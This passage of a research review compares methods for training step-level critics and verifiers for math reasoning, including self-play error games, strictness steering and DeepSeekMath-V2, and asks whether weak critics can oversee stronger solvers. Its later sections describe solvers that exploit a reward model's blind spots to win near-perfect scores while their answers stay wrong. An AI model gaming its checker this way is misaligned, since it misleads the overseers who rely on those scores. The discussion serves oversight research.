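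Whether a method needs a referee depends largely on what it is meant to produce. SPC and APRM train judges and need a referee to label the steps those judges learn from, while GASP trains a better solver and doesn't need one. But that solver can't provide the independent check that Chen and colleagues want from a critic, and its low rate of self-correction suggests that it has trouble checking its own work. An SPC critic can also work with a new solver straight away, while GASP has to train each solver separately.

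### The game outside mathematics

The same contest can work without a mathematical solution to check. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to recognize answers unsupported by the documents supplied with a question. A generator writes plausible but unsupported answers, and its reward is the share of ten attempts in which the detector misses the problem. If the detector misses it all ten times, the generator gets nothing, because the detector would have no successful attempt to learn from. An answer counts as unsupported if it lacks the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the documents. Evasive answers lose the generator a point. Without the checks for support, the generator began writing faithful answers, which the detector rightly accepted. SPC's generator similarly got worse at producing real errors without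 the penalty for failed rewrites. With all the checks in place, nine of ten answers the team inspected by hand were really unsupported.

Yang and colleagues also ran the control experiment that SPC lacks. They trained one detector against a generator that kept learning and another against a generator that stayed fixed, giving each detector the same amount of training. On a collection of 11 tests, the detector started at 82.5. After one round, the scores were nearly equal, at 83.8 with the learning generator and 83.3 with the fixed one. After two rounds, they were 84.4 and 73.6. The comparison uses a single small model, Qwen3-4B, but it suggests that a learning generator matters less for the first gains than for preventing a collapse when training continues. On RAGTruth, a separate test with human labels, a 7-billion-parameter detector rose from 72.9 after one round to 74.3 after three, about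 level with GPT-4o's 74.5. Like SPC's critic, this detector had started from human labels.

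## Errors and solvers the critic did not train against

SPC and APRM train the critic on errors that another model deliberately inserted into correct work, but in use the critic is applied to solvers' unintentional errors. The solver may also be newer and stronger than any in the critic's training data.

### From planted errors to natural ones

SPC's results are the best evidence that practice on planted errors carries over to solvers' own mistakes. Every wrong step in its game was planted, yet the critic became more accurate on three datasets in which people had marked such mistakes. Juneja and colleagues likewise report that, on a subset of PRM800K's test steps, APRM agreed with human labels more often than the PRMs they compared it with.

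Before self-play began, SPC's critic was trained on natural errors, in 12,400 critiques of incorrect PRM800K steps. Its results therefore show that planted errors can supplement natural ones in training, but not that they can replace them. Chen and colleagues did not compare a critic trained on planted errors with one trained on the same solvers' own mistakes. After self-play, the critic caught 52.8% of the errors in DeltaBench's long solutions, down from 64.0% before.

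Training on planted errors may not work even when they resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach self-correction by training models on planted errors. For multiplication, the researchers collected 100 of a model's own mistakes, then sampled 10,000 planted errors at the same point in each solution. Nearly every natural mistake appeared among the planted ones, but the training still failed to produce self-correction. GASP's models similarly recovered from planted errors far more often than from their own. Both results concern models checking their own work, which is probably harder than judging someone else's.

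### Two theorems used without their conditions

Juneja and colleagues print two mistakes that APRM accepted. In the first, a solver has to decide whether this series converges:

Σ (−1)^⌊√n⌋ / √n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

⌊√n⌋ is the square root of n rounded down. The solver applies the alternating series test on the grounds that 1/√n shrinks to zero and the terms alternate in sign. The test requires the sign to change at every term, but here the first three terms are negative, the next five positive and the next seven negative, so it doesn't apply. The solution also includes the false claim that the series converges absolutely (that it would converge even if every term were positive). In fact, the sum of 1/√n grows without limit.

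Juneja and colleagues comment that the series converges only conditionally, which is also wrong. The block of terms with ⌊√n⌋ = k has 2k + 1 terms, each between 1/(k + 1) and 1/k in size, so its total approaches 2 in size as k grows. The running total therefore keeps swinging between about −2.2 and −0.2, and the series diverges. An automatic referee that used their comment as its answer key would penalize the right answer.

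The second problem asks whether, for positive a, b and c that add up to 3,

a/(1 + a²) + b/(1 + b²) + c/(1 + c²) ≤ 3/2

The solver calls f(x) = x/(1 + x²) concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, and applies Jensen's inequality. This says that the average of a concave function's values is at most its value at the average, which gives an upper bound of 3f(1) = 3/2. But f is concave only between 0 and √3, and one of the three numbers could be 2, so the argument fails. The inequality is still true because (x − 1)² is never negative, so 1 + x² is at least 2x and each fraction is at most 1/2.

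Juneja and colleagues suggest that their generator has difficulty writing errors of this kind, perhaps because it is too small. The referee may contribute just as much to the problem.

### What the game leaves out

An error enters the critic's training data only if the generator writes it and the referee recognizes it. To detect other errors, the critic has to rely on their resemblance to those it trained on.

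SPC's generator rewrites only one step at a time, so it can't plant a flaw that develops gradually over many steps. The completion test detects only errors that change the final answer. If a generator wrote the faulty use of Jensen's inequality, a solver continuing from it would still answer that the inequality holds, so the program would treat the rewrite as a failure.

APRM's rules can miss a different kind of error. Suppose a reference step shows that x isn't zero before dividing both sides of an equation by x, and the generator deletes that justification. The equation is unchanged, so the step still passes the symbolic and numeric checks. Only the check on theorems and their conditions could catch the omission, and a program that could do this reliably would already be a good critic.

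Both games also penalize the generator for an error that the referee misses, so the generator learns to avoid the kinds of errors the referee tends to miss. The critic then trains on even fewer of these errors than an untrained generator would have produced.

### Errors by frontier models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) contains the kind of errors that these games are likely to miss. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, among the strongest models of the time, wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours checking the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions and marked 780 steps wrong. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a judge can't succeed by knowing the final result.

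A step counts as correct only if it is adequately supported, and a step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. This is stricter than SPC's criterion, which is whether a step is correct given the steps before it. The difference doesn't arise when the task is to find the first error.

The table gives two scores for some of the 29 models tested. Each score is a harmonic mean, as in ProcessBench, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero.

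| Model | Judging every step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 45.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B, a PRM | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a PRM | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.8 | 16.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, more than twice its score here. Weak judges fail mainly by accepting nearly every step. In one case, Gemini concluded that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agreed at one point, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. Like APRM's failures, Gemini's error is a gap in the justification rather than a wrong calculation.

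The 29 models included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model SPC's critic started from, but not the critic itself. That base model's scores imply that it accepted about 84% of correct steps and rejected only about 13% of wrong ones. In Chen and colleagues' test on PRM800K, the same model rejected most steps, both correct and wrong. The two tests use different instructions and solutions, so a model's tendency to accept or reject steps in one does not reliably predict its tendency in the other.

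Pandit and colleagues also found that longer reasoning helps a judge. The score of gpt-oss-20B for judging every step rose from 59.7 to 70.9 when it was allowed to reason for longer, while a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements scored barely higher than a single one. This is a reason to doubt SPC's use of short critiques, which Chen and colleagues chose partly for speed.

### Lenient and harsh judges

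A judge may tend to accept too much or reject too much. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of this tendency inside the model. In one ProcessBench solution, the solver simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B, as the judge, repeats the wrong result and approves it. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model had settled on its verdict before it wrote the analysis.

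To test this, they recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the blank line before its analysis of a step. They averaged these states over cases where the model rightly rejected a wrong step, did the same for cases where it wrongly accepted one, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, d, is a direction from lenient to strict. While the model judged new solutions, they shifted its state h at each blank line:

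h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

Here α sets the strength of the push, and the rest of the formula keeps the state's size unchanged. At the best setting on ProcessBench's MATH problems, the push towards strictness cut wrongly accepted solutions by a third. A similar push towards leniency cut wrongly rejected solutions by 56.5%. After the strict push, the model worked out x + 59 itself.

SPC's critic may have the same problem, even though it writes its analysis before its verdict. If the critic already tends toward accepting or rejecting a step before it writes the analysis, part of the analysis may only justify that verdict.

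Pushing every judgement in the same direction either increases both the errors caught and the false alarms, or reduces both. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict whether a solution is correct and used the prediction to choose the direction. On *Hard2Verify*, this raised Qwen3-8B's score for finding the first error from 29.1 to 33.4, but the model still located that error in only 21.5% of flawed solutions.

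Specialized judges may go out of date quickly. Without critic training, Qwen3-8B scores 65.9 on ProcessBench's original task, about twice the 32.6 of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues report results only for critics built from the older model, so it is unclear how much self-play would improve a newer one.

### Proofs at university level

By July 2026, stronger models were still missing many errors in advanced proofs. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 888 proofs that language models had written for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. They deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic judge gave inconsistent verdicts, so the set is harder than an ordinary sample. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix.

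The table shows how often each model reached the right verdict, and how often it rejected an invalid proof for reasons that matched the experts'. The last column shows each model's score for writing undergraduate-level proofs, as graded by an automatic judge that Kong and colleagues trained.

| Model | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs | Rejects them for sound reasons | Writing proofs |
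|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 | 27.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best combined score, 65.1, when reasons counted as well as verdicts. Testing only verdicts, as Chen and colleagues did for SPC, would have overstated how good all of these judges are.

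Kong and colleagues examined the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh and Intern-S2-Preview-35B had accepted. Nearly 90% contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, or a structural flaw, such as an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5-xhigh seldom made structural errors in its own proofs but often missed them in others', so a model that avoids an error when writing proofs may still miss it when checking them.

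### Learning from graded proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, train a judge without planting any errors. Their verifier reads a whole proof, lists its problems and gives it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1, where 1 means complete and rigorous. Experts had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. The verifier's reward for its score is

1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score. Like the reward for SPC's critic, this one ignores the reasons behind the judgement.

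Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to grade the verifier's criticisms as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do this automatically. They multiplied the verifier's reward for its score by the meta-verifier's grade for its criticisms, so an invented flaw lowers the reward even when the score is right. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier awarded those grades, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly, without its criticisms getting better.

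The verifier then supplies the reward for training a prover, the model that writes the proofs. As the prover improves, its errors become harder to find, and its proofs become new training material for the verifier. The prover takes the place of SPC's sneaky generator, but its errors are natural because it is trying to write correct proofs.

For the last two cycles of training, a program labelled the new proofs without human help. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every reported flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof gets their score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets a 1. The program discards the rest or sends them to experts.

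Repeating the analysis helps when the verifier sometimes detects an error. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding it, 64 independent analyses all miss it only about once in 850 proofs. But if the verifier can't detect the error at all, the flawed proof gets a perfect score and becomes a misleading example, so this method, like the games, can reinforce its own blind spots.

The resulting model, which relied heavily on the verifier to select and refine proofs, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

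| | SPC | APRM | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input at the start | Step labels from PRM800K | Reference solutions from MATH | Expert scores for proofs and for criticisms of them |
| Needed for a new training problem | A final answer and a solver that can often reach it | A trusted worked solution | Expert scores at first, later only the problem |
| Source of errors | Planted | Planted | The prover's own |
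| Check on the judge's reasons | None | The judge gives none | Meta-verifier |

SPC and APRM need fewer resources because they can use existing data and small models, but they can only train on problems that someone has already solved. DeepSeekMath-V2 first needs experts to grade olympiad-level proofs, but it can then train on problems with no known answer, where an independent judge would be most useful.

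### When a solver learns from the judge

The tests above all use a fixed set of solutions, but a solver trained on a judge's scores changes its solutions in response to them. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found that solvers trained this way can earn nearly perfect scores from a PRM while most of their answers stay wrong.

High accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that a critic will catch a solver's errors once the solver has trained against it. Suppose a test has 1,000 wrong steps and the critic misses ten, all of the same kind, so its error recall is 99%. Training a solver on the critic's approval makes that kind of error more common, because it is the only kind that earns a reward. If it grows to half of the solver's errors, the critic misses half of them and still scores 99% on the test.

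*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, also concludes that the harm from a judge's errors depends less on how many there are than on whether the solver can find and repeat them. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong approvals that the solver can exploit can stall progress or make performance collapse. The survey recommends testing a judge both on solutions from the solver it is training and on deliberate attempts to fool it.

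SPC's generator already tries to fool the critic, which is an advantage over a fixed test. But a solver in training can exploit any weakness in the critic that raises the solver's score, including ones the generator can't exploit.

### A weak generator and a strong solver

Scalable oversight requires critics that can check solvers stronger than themselves, so it matters whether a critic can learn to check a much stronger solver by training against a generator no stronger than itself.

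One reason for optimism is that the generator only has to introduce an error into a correct step, not solve the problem, so a strong solver could supply steps that neither player could have produced. SPC already does this on a small scale, with 7-billion-parameter players working on steps from a 32-billion-parameter solver. The resulting critic also helped that solver in search. Juneja and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter PRM to guide solvers with up to 120 billion parameters, and it did slightly better than the PRMs they compared it with.

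Kong and colleagues give further evidence that a weaker model can learn to judge a stronger one's work. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections. On 94 held-out proofs, training raised its combined score for verdicts from 61.5 to 82.1. GPT-5.5-xhigh, a far better prover, scored 70.6. The trained model led mostly because it accepted more valid proofs. It rejected 85% of invalid proofs and GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 80%, but this difference is too small to mean much on so few proofs, and the trained model needed eight readings of each proof to reach 85%. It also learned from natural errors that experts had explained, which a weak generator can't supply.

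Pandit and colleagues argue more generally that checking is easier than solving. When models judged their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share they had written correctly. This is easy to achieve, because a judge that accepts every step is right only about the correct ones, which already makes the two shares equal. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

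In their other results, however, errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, were the easiest for every judge to catch, and Claude Sonnet 4 seldom caught errors by the other two. Kong and colleagues compared 11 models on a shared set of doctoral-level problems and found that the better provers were usually better at rejecting invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). Proof-writing skill was a poor predictor of overall accuracy as a judge, because some strong provers also rejected many valid proofs.

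Strong solvers also make different mistakes. Of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failed proofs, 44% went wrong in strategy, by misreading the problem or trying to prove the wrong thing. For Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the share was 27%, and faulty reasoning was more common. A generator that edits one step of a correct solution is poorly suited to imitating a plausible plan that was wrong from the start.

The completion test also makes it harder to use a weak generator on difficult problems. If only a strong solver can finish a problem, that solver has to write the continuations, and it will often repair the weak generator's errors. The program discards the rewrites that the solver repairs. The few that survive would be valuable because even a strong solver fails to correct them, but a weak generator may rarely produce them. APRM's better results with a larger generator are weak evidence for this.

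A weak generator can therefore probably teach a critic to catch local slips in a stronger solver's work, at least on problems with known answers. There is little reason to think it can teach more than that, because the errors that judges miss most often in advanced proofs are unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments, which neither game's referee reliably detects. A direct test would be to train two critics on the same strong solver's steps, one against a weak generator and one against a strong generator, and compare how well they catch the solver's own errors.
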